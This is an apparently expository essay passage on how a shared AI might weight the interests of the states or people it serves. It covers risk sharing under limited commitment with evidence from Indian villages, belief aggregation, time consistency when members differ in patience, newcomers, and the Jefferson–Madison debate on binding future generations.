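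$$\text{current weight of } j \;\propto\; w_j + \text{all the increases that } j \text{ has needed so far}$$

where the increase is zero in any period when member *j* would have stayed anyway, and otherwise just large enough to keep it. With square-root utilities, weights of 0.5 each give A and B an equal split. Raising B's weight to about 0.61 gives the 40/60 split, and after rescaling the weights to add up to one, A has 0.45 and B has 0.55.

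Unlike the founders' updating rule, which rewards members for predicting the evidence well, this rule rewards them for having a better option outside the group. An AI could use both, and a member who had lost a bet would then never fall below its fallback. The assumption that members who leave take nothing with them matters a great deal, because a state that could leave with a copy of the AI would have a much better fallback. Founders who want stable weights therefore have a reason to make the system hard to copy.

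When one member of a group of three or more needs a larger share to stay, the others each give up part of theirs. Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002) show in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* that, under a common assumption about attitudes to risk, members who are content to stay keep the same ratio between their shares. For example, if three members get 30, 60 and 30, and the third now needs 48 to stay, the first two drop to 24 and 48. The second still gets twice as much as the first.

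### How patience limits what members can promise

Ligon and colleagues also consider two households that earn the same, each with a one in ten chance every year of losing half its income. When only one is unlucky, the other can help. The helper gives up income now in return for help later, when the luck is reversed, so its willingness depends on how much it values the future, which is measured by its discount factor. With a discount factor above 0.965, the households share all their risk. Between 0.855 and 0.965 they share some of it, and below 0.855 neither ever helps the other. *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1996) found a similar division more generally. Sufficiently patient people should share risk completely in the long run, but for less patient people even the best agreement they can keep always leaves some risk unshared.

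A discount factor also has to include the chance that the arrangement won't last. If a state thinks there's a 10% chance each year that the agreement will collapse for some unrelated reason, its discount factor can't be above 0.9. In the households' case, that limit would rule out full sharing, however much the state cared about the future.

When the two households share only some of their risk, the help resembles a loan. The unlucky household receives a transfer, then pays some of it back each year until one household again has a bad year while the other doesn't. The old debt then disappears, and the new transfer depends only on who has just been unlucky. More generally, once the AI has to raise a member's share to keep that member from leaving, what the member gets no longer depends on what it owed before. This is a risk for anyone who plans to give first and collect later, as Alice did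 in her deal over the forest.

### Evidence from three Indian villages

Nobody has observed several states sharing a powerful AI, but there are good records of villagers who help each other through bad years without a court to enforce repayment. Ligon and colleagues used a survey of three villages in southern India that followed 34 households in Aurepalle, 36 in Shirapur and 36 in Kanzara over six years. They measured consumption as spending on food and clothing.

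Robert Townsend had earlier found that families in these villages consumed somewhat more when their own incomes rose. If households had pooled all their risk, a family's consumption would have depended on how the whole village was doing, not on its own harvest. Limited commitment could explain the difference, because a household with a good harvest has less to lose by keeping it and may need a larger share to go on cooperating.

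To test the explanation, Ligon and colleagues set each household's starting weight from its consumption in the first year. They then used the rule of least adjustment to predict later consumption from households' actual incomes, choosing the values for patience, dislike of risk and the penalty for breaking an agreement that gave the best fit. The table shows what percentage of a change in a household's share of village income passed through to its share of village consumption. The figure would be zero under full pooling and 100% if nobody shared.

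| Village | Actual | Predicted by least adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Aurepalle | 28% | 12.5% |
| Shirapur | 12% | 12.5% |
| Kanzara | 13% | 13% |

The match is very close in two villages but poor in Aurepalle, where consumption followed income more than twice as closely as the model predicted. Ligon and colleagues nevertheless describe the predictions as in line with the actual responses. They have some further support for this, because the difference between actual and predicted consumption had almost no relation to household income across the three villages taken together.

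These predictions come from a version of the model fitted to changes in consumption. That version predicts far more inequality between rich and poor households than the villages had. A version fitted to the level of consumption gets the inequality roughly right, but predicts that consumption hardly responds to income. Its predictions had correlations of 0.73, 0.62 and 0.76 with actual consumption in the three villages, compared with 0.60, 0.57 and 0.69 for full pooling.

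A simpler model did nearly as well, with correlations only 0.003 to 0.026 lower. In that model, shares return to their starting values as soon as nobody would leave, so a member who gets a larger share doesn't keep it. The village data are therefore better evidence that the temptation to leave limits sharing than that gains should last in the way the theory recommends.

The model also leaves out saving, which may matter. Recorded income was between 1.2 and 2.9 times recorded consumption in every village and year, so either the figures are wrong or people were saving a lot. A household with savings can cope more easily alone, so leaving is a better option for it than the model assumes.

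How much of this carries over to states sharing an AI depends on why their fallbacks change. A farmer with a good harvest this year may have a bad one next year, so he has a reason to stay on good terms with the neighbours. A state that has pulled ahead in computing power may expect to stay ahead, and so have little use for insurance. Cooperation in a village of several hundred households also survives if one household stops cooperating, while an agreement between two states doesn't survive if one of them stops. We can't infer anything about AI from the particular percentages, but the villages do make it more plausible that a group can go on sharing for years without outside enforcement, as long as its terms concede something to whoever is doing well.

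States wouldn't have to rely on this alone. *Formal and Informal Risk Sharing in LDCs* (Dubois, Jullien and Magnac, 2008) models villagers who use formal contracts alongside informal agreements that nobody enforces. Two states might similarly let inspectors verify who has access to the data centres, and rely on each side's interest in continuing the agreement to uphold the division of benefits.

### Letting a useful newcomer in

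Suppose A gets 40 and B gets 60, and a third state, C, asks to join. C could get 20 alone, and its data centres would raise the total from 100 to 130. C adds 30 and needs only 20, which leaves 10 to share. A split of 43 for A, 63 for B and 24 for C makes all three better off.

C could rescue an agreement that was about to fail. If B's fallback is 75 and A's is 30, no split of 100 units gives both of them at least their fallback. With C, there are 130 units to divide and the three fallbacks total 125, so A could get 32, B 76 and C 22.

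Least adjustment doesn't determine how much of the extra 10 C should receive, because C has no earlier share to adjust. If C's share is between 20 and 30, C is willing to join and the founders don't have to lose anything. They still have to bargain over the exact amount or appeal to some idea of fairness.

A larger membership also means more groups of members who could leave together. Bold, in *Implications of Endogenous Group Formation for Efficient Risk-Sharing*, points out an inconsistency in the standard models, which assume that a whole group can coordinate on an agreement but that a smaller group inside it can't. Suppose A, B and C share 120 equally and each could get 20 alone. Nobody would leave alone, but if A and B could get 90 together, they would do better without C. To keep them, C would have to accept 30, leaving 45 each for A and B. If every pair could get 90, no division of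 the 120 would keep all three members. The three pairs would need a total of 270, but their shares would add up to only 240, because each member belongs to two pairs.

So far C has received only a share of the benefits. If C also gets a vote, the founders have to consider how C will use it. *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions and Clubs* (Sonin, Egorov and Acemoglu, 2008) starts from the fact that in private clubs, political coalitions and international unions, the current members decide who may join and how the group will make its later decisions. Anyone voting on a change therefore has to consider what the changed group will do later.

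Suppose A and B are back to an equal split, and admitting a member takes a majority of the current members. Suppose also that C has an ally, D, which needs much the same things from the AI as B and C do. A could get 30 alone, and C and D could get 20 each.

| Members | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| A, B and C | 55 | 51 | 24 | 20 |
| A, B, C and D | 42 | 54 | 34 | 25 |

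Both founders would gain from admitting C. But once C had a vote, B and C would both gain from admitting D and could outvote A. A would then have 42, less than the 50 it started with. A foresees this and votes against C, which is enough to keep C out because there are only two members. If D didn't exist, A would vote to admit C.

The four states would get 155 in total if they all belonged, but the refusal keeps C and D outside and the total at 140. The other three could promise A 10 a year out of the 23 they would gain, which would take A to 52 and leave all four states better off. But once D joined, B, C and D would hold three of the four votes and could cancel the payment. A couldn't credibly threaten to leave over it, since it would get 42 by staying without the payment and only 30 by leaving.

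The founders could admit C with a weight but no vote, but then only C's fallback would protect it from later cuts. Or they could give every member a veto over further admissions. A would then accept C and block D, so the group would get only part of the possible gain. All four could join if the AI guaranteed A a payment that no majority could cancel, but the states would have to trust the AI to keep paying even when three of the four told it to stop.

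### Threats, and people who can't leave

B's share rose from 50 to 60 because B became better able to leave, not because it contributed more to the joint system or needed more from it. If maintaining the new capacity used up 5 of B's units a year, B would still gain 5 units overall, but the two states together would lose 5. A rule that raises the weight of anyone who could leave therefore rewards members for preparing to leave.

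Least adjustment does limit the reward for a better fallback, though. Suppose B's fallback had risen from 30 to 45. B was already getting 50, so least adjustment changes nothing. If the members bargained afresh and divided their gains over their fallbacks equally, B would get 57.5 and A 42.5. With a fallback of 60, B would get 60 under least adjustment and 65 by bargaining afresh.

The difference is larger when one side can threaten to harm the other. Suppose B could also sabotage A's industry if the agreement ended, reducing A's fallback to 10. Fresh bargaining would then give B 75 and A 25. Under least adjustment the split stays at 60/40, because lowering A's fallback doesn't raise B's.

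A powerful state might refuse to accept this restraint. Ligon and colleagues note that members can sustain their agreement by giving anyone who breaks it only the minimum needed to keep them in. The other members then have no reason to reopen the terms, because they are already getting as much as they can. If B demanded 65, A would keep offering 60, and B would have nothing to gain by leaving. But this works only if A holds firm, and B may think it won't.

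B may also be bluffing. In the models, members can see each other's fallbacks, which is reasonable for a neighbour's harvest but less so for a secret computing programme. If A gives in, it gets 40 whether or not the threat was real. If it refuses, it gets 30 when B really can leave and 50 when B can't. A should give in only if it thinks the threat is more likely than not to be real. Inspections would help A decide, and would also help B if it really can leave.

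Members can reduce the problem by making it harder to gain from leaving. Ligon and colleagues discuss households that are likely to be tempted to leave later and so deposit a kind of bond with others in the village. States could do the same by placing some of their data centres under joint control. Helping outsiders can make leaving more attractive. Ligon and colleagues cite work by Attanasio and Ríos-Rull on compulsory public insurance, which can leave people worse off because it makes life outside their private arrangements more comfortable and so weakens those arrangements. If the AI guaranteed generous benefits to non-members, expelled members would be safer, but every member would also have more reason to leave.

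The unborn have no fallback and can't threaten to leave, so least adjustment can only reduce any share the founders give them. Suppose A and B each get 40, and the AI invests the remaining 20 for people not yet born. When B's fallback rises to 52, A and the unborn give up the extra 12 in proportion to their shares, which leaves A with 32 and the unborn with 16. If A's fallback then rises to 40, B can't take any less without leaving, so the extra 8 all comes from the unborn, who are left with 8. Their share doesn't recover if the fallbacks later drop, because members who are content to stay keep the existing ratio between their shares.

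A defender of renegotiation can reply that a fixed share wouldn't protect the unborn either. If the AI insisted on keeping 20 for them, the two states would have only 80 to share. They could get 92 between them by leaving, so they would leave, and the unborn would then depend on whatever each state chose to do for its own descendants. This is correct given those fallbacks, but the founders can influence them.

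At the founding, A and B could put some of their computing capacity into a trust that works for future people and would keep the capacity if the agreement ended. Suppose this would later reduce A's fallback from 40 to 34 and B's from 52 to 43, and give future people a fallback of 15. The AI would then have to raise B's share only to 43, leaving 38 for A and 19 for future people. Future people would keep nearly all their original share, because A and B would have less to gain by leaving and the trust could continue without them. A and B would have to set up the trust before either became stronger than the other, and make sure that neither could later take the capacity back.

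## Whether the aggregate keeps to its own plan

Members of a shared AI often give something up now because they expect a benefit later, as Alice did when she let Bob use the AI's capacity in return for a protected forest. Such deals are worth little if the AI is likely to abandon them. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2021) gives the example of a planner who starts an expensive project one year and cancels it halfway through the next.

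The founders could order the AI to follow its first plan whatever happens, but then later changes to the weights would have no effect. So it matters whether the plan is still best under the weights in force later. It may stop being best because members disagree about facts, some are more patient than others, or somebody has joined.

### Resetting the weights after the evidence comes in

Suppose Alice and Bob's robot starts with equal weights and returns to them after it has seen the cake. Before it looks, it plans to carry out the bet on the colour, which both of them prefer to an even split. Then it sees a red cake. With equal weights, giving Alice the whole cake scores 15 and splitting it scores 20, so the robot splits it.

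The plan already covered a red cake, and neither person's wishes have changed. The robot abandons the plan because its new weights contain no record of who predicted red. Under the founders' updating rule, Alice would have got the cake.

An AI that merges its members' beliefs into one set, as Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed, and leaves the weights alone can still break its plans if it takes a plain average of the beliefs. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) shows this with a variation on the duel between two gentlemen, here called Max and Otto. Max will win if he is stronger. Otto will win if he is stronger or has a better weapon.

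| | Max is stronger | Otto is stronger | Otto has a better weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max's probabilities | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| Otto's probabilities | 15% | 15% | 70% |
| Plain average | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Geometric average | 50.4% | 12.2% | 37.4% |

Both men then learn that Otto doesn't have a better weapon. Max now thinks there is about a 94% chance that he is stronger, and Otto thinks the chances are even. Averaging these new opinions gives Max a 72% chance of winning. But if the group had applied Bayes' rule to its earlier average, it would have compared 50% with 10% and given Max an 83% chance.

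The gap is large enough to reverse a decision. Max and Otto both value winning at 1, but Max values dying at −5 and Otto values it at 0. On average, a win for Max is worth 0.5 to the group, a win for Otto is worth −2, and not duelling is worth 0. Planning ahead, the group calculates that a duel would be worth 0.08 if Otto turned out to have no better weapon, so it plans to go ahead in that case. When the group then learns that he has no better weapon and averages the two men's opinions afresh, the duel is worth −0.19 and the group calls it off.

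Max had given this news a probability of 90% and Otto 30%. Updating the old average therefore gives Max's new opinion three times the weight of Otto's, which is how the founders' rule would have changed their weights. Averaging their new opinions instead counts the two equally, so the group makes the same mistake as the robot that went back to equal weights. Dietrich notes that letting the weights depend on what the members currently believe doesn't help, unless one person's beliefs get all the weight.

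He solves this by averaging geometrically. For two people with equal say, the group multiplies their probabilities for each possibility, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. When the news rules out the better weapon, Max's other probabilities all grow by the same factor, and so do Otto's. These factors cancel out when the group compares the two remaining possibilities. Whether the group averages before or after the news, the odds on Max being stronger are about 4.1 to 1, his chance of winning is 80%, and the duel is worth 0.01, so the group does what it planned.

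Dietrich proves that, with three or more possibilities, this is the only method that meets three conditions. The group must update by Bayes' rule, its preferences must vary smoothly with its members' preferences, and it must be indifferent between two options whenever its members all are and share all their beliefs. Utilities still combine as a weighted sum. With only two possibilities, such as a red or a green cake, a plain average also works, because any news leaves only one of them possible.

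Geometric averaging needs no record of past predictions, which makes it attractive for a group that newcomers may join. But it stays consistent by ruling out the bets that the founders' rule allows. Like a plain average, it makes the robot plan to split the cake, and before the news about the weapon, it makes the group value the duel at −0.74 although both men want to fight. If Mongin is right about spurious unanimity, this isn't much of a loss, but it would matter to two states that will sign only if they can bet.

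The method also gives a lot of power to anyone who is certain, because if one member gives something a probability of zero, the group's probability is zero too. This is useful when the member has learned something the others don't know, since the whole group then acts on it, but dangerous when the member is wrong. On the frozen lake, a member that was wrongly certain lost its own weight, but here it would impose its mistake on everybody.

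The results also depend on how finely the operators divide the possibilities. Suppose Alice thinks the chance of a red cake is 80% and Bob thinks it is 50%. Their geometric average is 67%. The operators then split the other possibility, green, into light and dark. Alice gives these 19% and 1%, and Bob gives them 1% and 49%. The group's probability of red rises to 85%, although neither person has changed their mind about red. A plain average would have stayed at 65%. Dietrich replies that plain averaging isn't stable in practice either, because people's own beliefs tend to shift when they start thinking about finer possibilities. Even so, whoever writes the list of possibilities for a shared AI could influence its beliefs without misreporting anything.

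### Members who differ in patience

Plans can also fail when everyone agrees about the facts. Suppose Alice's discount factor is 0.5, Bob's is 0.9, and their AI gives them equal weights. It can give each of them a benefit of 10 now or 14 next period. Waiting is worth 7 to Alice and 12.6 to Bob, an average of 9.8, so the AI chooses the 10 now.

One period earlier, the AI would have planned to wait for the 14. At that point, the 10 is one period away and worth 5 to Alice and 9 to Bob, an average of 7. The 14 is two periods away and worth 3.5 to Alice and 11.34 to Bob, an average of 7.42. When the next period arrives, the AI drops its plan and takes the 10.

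Alice wants the 10 and Bob wants the 14 at both dates, and only the strength of their preferences changes. When the choice is immediate, Alice prefers the 10 by 3 and Bob prefers the 14 by 2.6, so Alice gets her way. One period earlier, Bob would get his way, because Alice discounts more heavily than he does and her margin is only 1.5, against his 2.34.

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that this also happens when the group doesn't simply add up utilities. They assume that everybody experiences the same stream of benefits, and that each member has a constant discount factor and a smooth utility function that rises with the benefit. The group scores streams with its own smooth function, and must prefer one stream to another whenever all the members do. If the members' discount factors all differ, the group can be time-consistent only by following one member's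 preferences. The published version (2015) describes this as a choice between inconsistency and dictatorship. The theorem needs more than two periods, because with only two the group can use the average discount factor.

To see why an average fails over a longer stretch, suppose Alice and Bob's AI uses a constant discount factor of 0.7. Somebody offers them 48 extra units now and 100 extra units in two periods, in return for 140 units next period. Assume each unit is worth the same.

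| | Discount factor | Value of the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.5 | 48 − 70 + 25 = 3 |
| Bob | 0.9 | 48 − 126 + 81 = 3 |
| The AI | 0.7 | 48 − 98 + 49 = −1 |

The AI rejects an offer that both its members want. Alice likes it for the units she gets now, and Bob for the units he gets at the end. Such offers exist for every discount factor between 0.5 and 0.9. If the factor is above 0.9, the AI will accept some simple trades that both members would refuse. At 0.95, it would give up 10 units now for 10.8 next period, which even Bob would turn down. Feng and Ke's planner could be more patient than Bob only because it also counted later generations, who don't share the founders' reasons for refusing.

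Voting doesn't solve the problem. Jackson and Yariv describe three people, with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1, who vote on three streams of benefits. With illustrative numbers, the three people value the streams as follows.

| Benefits in periods 1, 2 and 3 | Factor 0 | Factor 0.5 | Factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| Late: 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| Early: 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

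A majority prefers late to steady, a different majority prefers early to late, and a third majority prefers steady to early. Whichever option a jury of these three people chose, two of them would vote to replace it. The person with the middle discount factor doesn't decide the outcome the way a median voter would in a vote on a single number.

### Anchoring the weights to the first date

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, accept the mathematics of the theorem but reject its conclusion about broken plans. They distinguish time consistency from two properties that are easy to confuse with it. Time invariance means that the group ranks future streams the same way whatever the date. Stationarity means that, at a single date, postponing two streams by the same amount doesn't change how the group ranks them.

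Any two of the three properties imply the third. Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency requires both time invariance and stationarity, so it demands more than keeping to a plan. A group that takes both Alice's and Bob's patience into account can't be stationary, as the choice between 10 and 14 showed. But it can still keep its plans if it gives up time invariance and lets the weights change with the date:

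$$\text{current weight of } j \;\propto\; w_j \times (\text{discount factor of } j)^{\text{periods since the start}}$$

If Alice and Bob each start with a weight of 0.5, one period later the AI multiplies Alice's weight by 0.5 and Bob's by 0.9, which gives 0.25 and 0.45. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are about 0.36 for Alice and 0.64 for Bob. Waiting for the 14 is now worth 0.36 × 7 + 0.64 × 12.6, or about 10.6, so the AI waits as it had planned.

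Jackson and Yariv acknowledge in a footnote that other economists define consistency as not overturning plans. They regard this as similar to their own definition when a group evaluates streams the same way in every period. An AI with a clock doesn't have to evaluate them that way, so Millner and Heal's reply succeeds for a shared AI with fixed members. The theorem rules out an AI that treats every date as the first.

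Zuber (2011), in *The aggregation of preferences*, found much the same limit by asking whether a group can ignore its past. If the group respects unanimity, ignores its history and is time-consistent, its members' utilities must be additive and its own objective must be a weighted sum of them. For the group to be stationary as well, all members must have the same constant discount rate. Zuber concludes that real people are unlikely to meet these conditions. Pakhnin explains that Zuber lets each person have their own stream of benefits, so the difficulty arises even when members don't have to share one.

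Millner and Heal defend their weights with a story about twins. Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune at 60, and a planner splits it equally. Ada is impatient and spends her half quickly, while Bertha saves. Ten years later, a time-invariant planner still treats the sisters' claims as equal, so she takes money from Bertha, who has more left, and gives it to Ada. Most people would think this unfair, because Ada has already had her share. A planner who anchors her weights to the day of the inheritance leaves Bertha's savings alone.

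The story is convincing, but it doesn't justify every use of the rule. Ada has less at 70 because she spent more in her sixties. But in the choice between 10 and 14, Alice's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.36 before the AI has given anybody anything, so she can't have used up her share. The only argument for holding her to the plan is that when the AI made it, the weights were equal and she cared less about the later periods.

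The effect also grows quickly. After ten periods, Bob's weight is about 357 times Alice's, which leaves her with 0.3% of the total weight. According to Pakhnin, when the members can divide the benefits between them, any efficient plan eventually gives almost everything to the most patient member, even if the difference in patience is tiny. The others get more in the early periods, but that may not satisfy Alice later, and if she can leave, she will want to renegotiate.

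A group could instead keep equal weights and plan around its own future reversals. Economists call such a planner sophisticated. It knows that it will later take the 10, so it doesn't count on the 14. Pakhnin reports a result by Drugeon and Wigniolle that if people differ only in patience, a sophisticated planner that weights them equally gives them equal amounts in every period. Alice therefore never loses her share. But she and Bob can't trade early benefits for later ones, even though both would be better off, judged from the outset, if they could.

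A sophisticated planner would also accept a worse project to prevent its later self from changing the plan. One period before the choice, the AI would rather have 13.3 units that it can't bring forward than 14 units that it will give up for 10 sooner.

### What people did in the laboratory

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) tested how people choose for a group whose members differ in patience. Sixty people at the University of California, Los Angeles, each made 38 choices that determined payments to others. The researchers assigned a discount factor to each group member and converted delayed benefits into smaller payments, so nobody had to wait for money.

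In one pair of choices, one member had a discount factor of 0.2 and another had 0.9. The planner could give each of them 105 units immediately or 160 units one period later. The immediate option was worth 105 to each member, and the delayed one was worth 32 to the first and 144 to the second. The other choice postponed both options by one period, which made the earlier option worth 21 and 95 and the later one 6 and 130. A planner who adds up these values picks the earlier option in the first choice (210 to 176) and the later option in the second (136 to 116). More than a third of the participants chose this way.

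Across all such pairs, 75% of the participants showed this present bias, and only one of the 60 was consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. About a third acted as though they cared only about the total, and the others also put some weight on equality.

Millner and Heal point out that these choices test stationarity. Each participant chose once between fixed options. Nobody made a plan, received the first benefit and then had a chance to change the plan. Someone who would have kept every plan could still have failed the test. The experiment is good evidence that people take both members' patience into account instead of picking one member to follow, but it can't show how often they would break their plans.

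Evidence from households fits Millner and Heal's view somewhat better. They discuss a 2014 study in which Adams and colleagues strongly rejected the idea that households behave as if all their members had the same discount factor. In the same data, Adams and colleagues found considerable support for a model in which members' weights shift over time in the way that keeps plans intact. Households, though, are small and have fairly stable membership.

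### A project that harms a newcomer

Now suppose that the founding states, A and B, agree about the facts and are equally patient. Their AI can start a project in which each of them loses 3 now and gains 8 on completion. A third state, C, would lose 20 if the project were completed. C joins after the project starts but before it is finished.

The AI at first serves only A and B, and it starts a plan that it expects to gain each of them 5. When C joins, the operators reset the weights to a third each. A and B have already lost 3 each to the initial work, and the AI can't recover that by stopping, so it compares only what would happen from here. Finishing would give A and B 8 each and take 20 from C, which scores (8 + 8 − 20) / 3 = −1.3. Stopping scores 0, so the AI stops, and A and B are left with their losses.

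If the founders foresee this, they won't start that project. Suppose they can instead choose a version that nobody can stop once it has begun. It is less efficient and still leaves C 20 worse off. Each founder gains only 4 overall, but that is better than losing 3 or doing nothing.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No project | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Project started and completed | 5 | 5 | −20 |
| Project started, then halted | −3 | −3 | 0 |
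| Irreversible version | 4 | 4 | −20 |

The operators recomputed the weights to take C's interests into account. Once the founders respond, C is exactly as badly off as if the AI had ignored it, and each founder has lost 1.

Suppose C joins only with probability *p*. The reversible project is then worth 5 − 8*p* to each founder, while the irreversible one is still worth 4, so the founders prefer the irreversible one whenever *p* is above one in eight. An AI that serves only A and B for now, and can predict that its weights will change, has the same reason to choose the irreversible project on their behalf as the sophisticated planner had to accept 13.3 units.

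Under renegotiation, A and B could still leave the agreement when C joins and complete the project without C, for 8 each, so C has to offer each of them at least 8 to stop. If C gives exactly that, A and B end up with 5 each and C with −16. The founders no longer need the irreversible version, and C does slightly better than under recomputed weights. But C is compensating the founders for not harming it, which gives them a reason to start harmful projects just to collect the compensation.

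### Consistency and the past

These cases suggest that an AI serving members with different beliefs or different patience can usually keep an efficient plan only if its weights depend on the past, although none of these authors draws that inference about newcomers. The weights depend on what each member predicted under the founders' rule, and on how long the agreement has run under Millner and Heal's rule. Under least adjustment, each member's weight includes every increase it has needed so far. The exceptions are groups whose members are equally patient and groups that use geometric averaging and give up their bets.

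A newcomer had no part in that past. It made no predictions and never agreed to a starting date, which leaves a lot of room for arbitrary choices. Suppose C joins Alice and Bob after ten periods, is as impatient as Alice, and gets the same starting weight as each founder. If the AI counts C's periods from the founding, C's weight is 0.3%, the same as Alice's. If it counts them from C's arrival, C's weight is 74%, because the founders' unscaled weights have been shrinking for ten periods and C's hasn't. Either rule is consistent if the founders adopt it at the start, so consistency gives no reason to choose one over the other.

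Geometric averaging also has trouble with newcomers, even though it needs no record. After the news about the weapon, the group gave Max an 80% chance of winning. If a third person joins who thinks his chance is only 10%, and all three have an equal say, the group's figure drops to 55%. This drop can overturn a plan even if nobody has learned anything new about the duel.

### When consistency is worth having

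The usual argument for consistency is that an inconsistent group loses out by its own standards. For example, one period in advance, the equal-weight AI that has to choose between 10 and 14 would pay a small fee to swap a claim on the 10 for a claim on the 14. In the next period, it would pay another fee to swap back. Alice and Bob would end up with the 10 they started with, minus two fees. Dietrich warns that outsiders, and even the group's own members, can exploit groups in this way.

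That argument is strong when the same people are present throughout, but weaker when C joins, because halting the project isn't a loss for everyone. A and B lose 3 each, while C avoids a loss of 20, so an observer who counted all three would approve of the halt. Millner and Heal make a similar distinction. Besides the twins, they imagine a country that discovers a huge oil field and has to decide in every generation how much to extract. They predict that each generation will follow the views of those then alive and overturn earlier plans, since past and future people have no voice in the decision, but they don't claim that this would be right.

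Consistency is also weak evidence that a plan is good. An AI that served only state A would always keep to its plan, and so would one that completed the project at C's expense. C can reasonably object to being bound by a plan merely because the founders want to finish it.

A plan can be flexible without being broken, because it can include instructions to stop. Suppose there is a 30% chance that C will join, and the AI gives C's interests full weight from the beginning in case it does. The reversible project then has an expected total value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 6 = 5.2, because the plan is to halt it if C joins. The irreversible version is worth 8 − 0.3 × 20 = 2, so the AI starts the reversible one. With recomputed weights, the founders would have chosen the irreversible version at these odds, since it is worth 4 to each of them and the reversible one only 2.6.

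Counting possible newcomers from the start therefore keeps the AI consistent and also protects C. However, each founder gives up 1.4 in expected value and has to be willing to sign on those terms. The founders also have to know roughly who might join and what would harm the newcomers. That is feasible for a neighbouring state whose rivers the project would pollute, but much harder for people born a century later.

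If the founders can't foresee the newcomers' interests, they could recompute the weights when newcomers arrive and forbid the AI to start anything irreversible before then. With a 30% chance that C will join, A and B would choose the reversible project, and the AI would halt it if C arrived. If C were certain to join, they wouldn't start the project at all. Nobody would have to guess C's values in advance. However, almost every large project is irreversible to some degree, so someone would have to decide how much irreversibility to allow. The founders might also get around the ban by delaying C's admission until the project was complete. The irreversible version is worth more to them as soon as the project becomes available, so the ban works only if they can't repeal it.

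## Whether founders may fix the weights for those who come later

The founders, A and B, may have good reasons to bind themselves with a ban they can't repeal, or with a weight, updating rule or promise that nobody can remove from the AI. But these would also bind everyone who arrives later, including people who aren't born yet.

The third state, C, can read the terms and stay outside, but Dora has no such choice. She is born in state A in year ten, and the shared AI helps to run the schools, hospitals and courts she grows up with. By the time she is old enough to object, she can't move anywhere outside its reach. An argument for binding later people has to hold for Dora as well as for C.

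### Jefferson's nineteen years

In a letter to James Madison of 6 September 1789, when France was drafting a constitution and the United States had a new government, Thomas Jefferson argued that one generation may not bind another. He started from the claim that the earth belongs to the living "in usufruct", which means they may use it and keep what it yields but don't own it outright. If a man could load his land with debts that outlived him, he could spend in his lifetime what the land would yield for generations, and the land would in effect belong to the dead. Heirs do pay inherited debts, but only because their society has a law requiring it. No such law governs relations between successive generations, so Jefferson thought they relate to each other as independent nations do.

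Jefferson then worked out how long a generation may bind itself. If everyone turned 21 on the same day and died 34 years later, they could make a contract for 34 years at 21, but for only one year at 54. Since real people come of age and die every day, he let a contract run until most of the adults alive at its signing are dead. In a mortality table by the French naturalist Buffon, half of all adults die within 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounded up to 19 years. He concluded that every constitution and law lapses after that, and that enforcing one for longer is "an act of force and not of right".

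Jefferson's objection applies even when the terms are ordinary. He imagines a French generation that borrows from bankers in Genoa, pays nothing for 19 years, and promises them 12.5% of the loan every year after that. At 5% interest, the debt would grow to about two and a half times the loan in those 19 years, so 12.5% of the loan is roughly 5% of the debt. The bankers are charging an ordinary rate, but Jefferson objects because the people who have to pay it didn't spend the money.

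Under this rule, the founders' weights would lapse when Dora was nine, so she would live under them as an adult only if somebody renewed them. But someone who was 20 at the founding would come of age a year later and spend 18 years under terms they had no say in.

The rule also counts deaths, so the founders' terms would never expire if people stopped dying. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that AI-driven medicine or digital copies of minds could keep today's powerful people in power indefinitely. The rule could instead count arrivals, so that the terms expire once newcomers outnumber the original adults. In Jefferson's figures, 10,675 people turn 21 each year in a society with 348,417 adults, so this would take 33 years even if nobody died. Counting arrivals also fits the complaint better,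 because old terms are objectionable when many people live under them without having had a part in them.

### What later people owe

In his reply of 4 February 1790, Madison accepted that the living have a claim to the earth in its natural state. But he argued that much of what they inherit is the work of the dead, and that anyone who benefits from that work takes on an obligation in return. A debt incurred to repel an invasion, for example, helps people who aren't born yet, and 19 years may be too short a time to pay it off. His condition was that later generations shouldn't owe more than earlier ones advanced.

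A and B could make the same claim, since they paid for the AI and took the risk that it would fail. Suppose they spent 100 units, and later members repay them through an extra share of the benefits worth 8 units a year. At 5% interest, this clears the debt in about 20 years. If the payments never stopped, they would be worth 160 units at the start, which would break Madison's condition.

A permanent extra weight is likely to break it by more, because the weight's value grows with the AI's output. A founders' bonus of 5% is worth 5 units a year when the AI produces 100, and 500 when it produces 10,000. What would have happened without the founders also matters. If somebody else would have built an equally safe AI two years later, A and B gave later people only two years of benefits.

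Madison thought that the living owe the dead more than money for the improvements they inherit, and that they can meet this obligation only by carrying out the wishes that came with those improvements. This is another reason to keep particular promises to the dead, such as the one to protect Alice's forest, but it doesn't give the founders a permanent weight in new decisions.

C can compare the benefits with the charge and decline both, but Dora received the benefits as a child and couldn't decline them. The founders may answer that she would have accepted if they could have asked her. This is convincing for clean water or protection from a dangerous AI, which nearly everyone wants. It is much less convincing for an upbringing in the founders' religion, so the founders can't be the only judges of what they gave her.

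Binding terms also give people the security to invest. Madison predicted that property would lose value as each expiry date approached and that people would work less steadily. Suppose a data centre costs 10 units and returns 2 a year for ten years. With ten years of the agreement left, the builder can count on getting back 20 units. With four years left, the builder can count on only 8, so nobody builds it, and Dora's generation inherits fewer data centres. But the founders could protect investors without fixing the weights for ever, either by renewing the terms well before they expire or by letting existing data centres keep their old terms while new weights apply to everything else.

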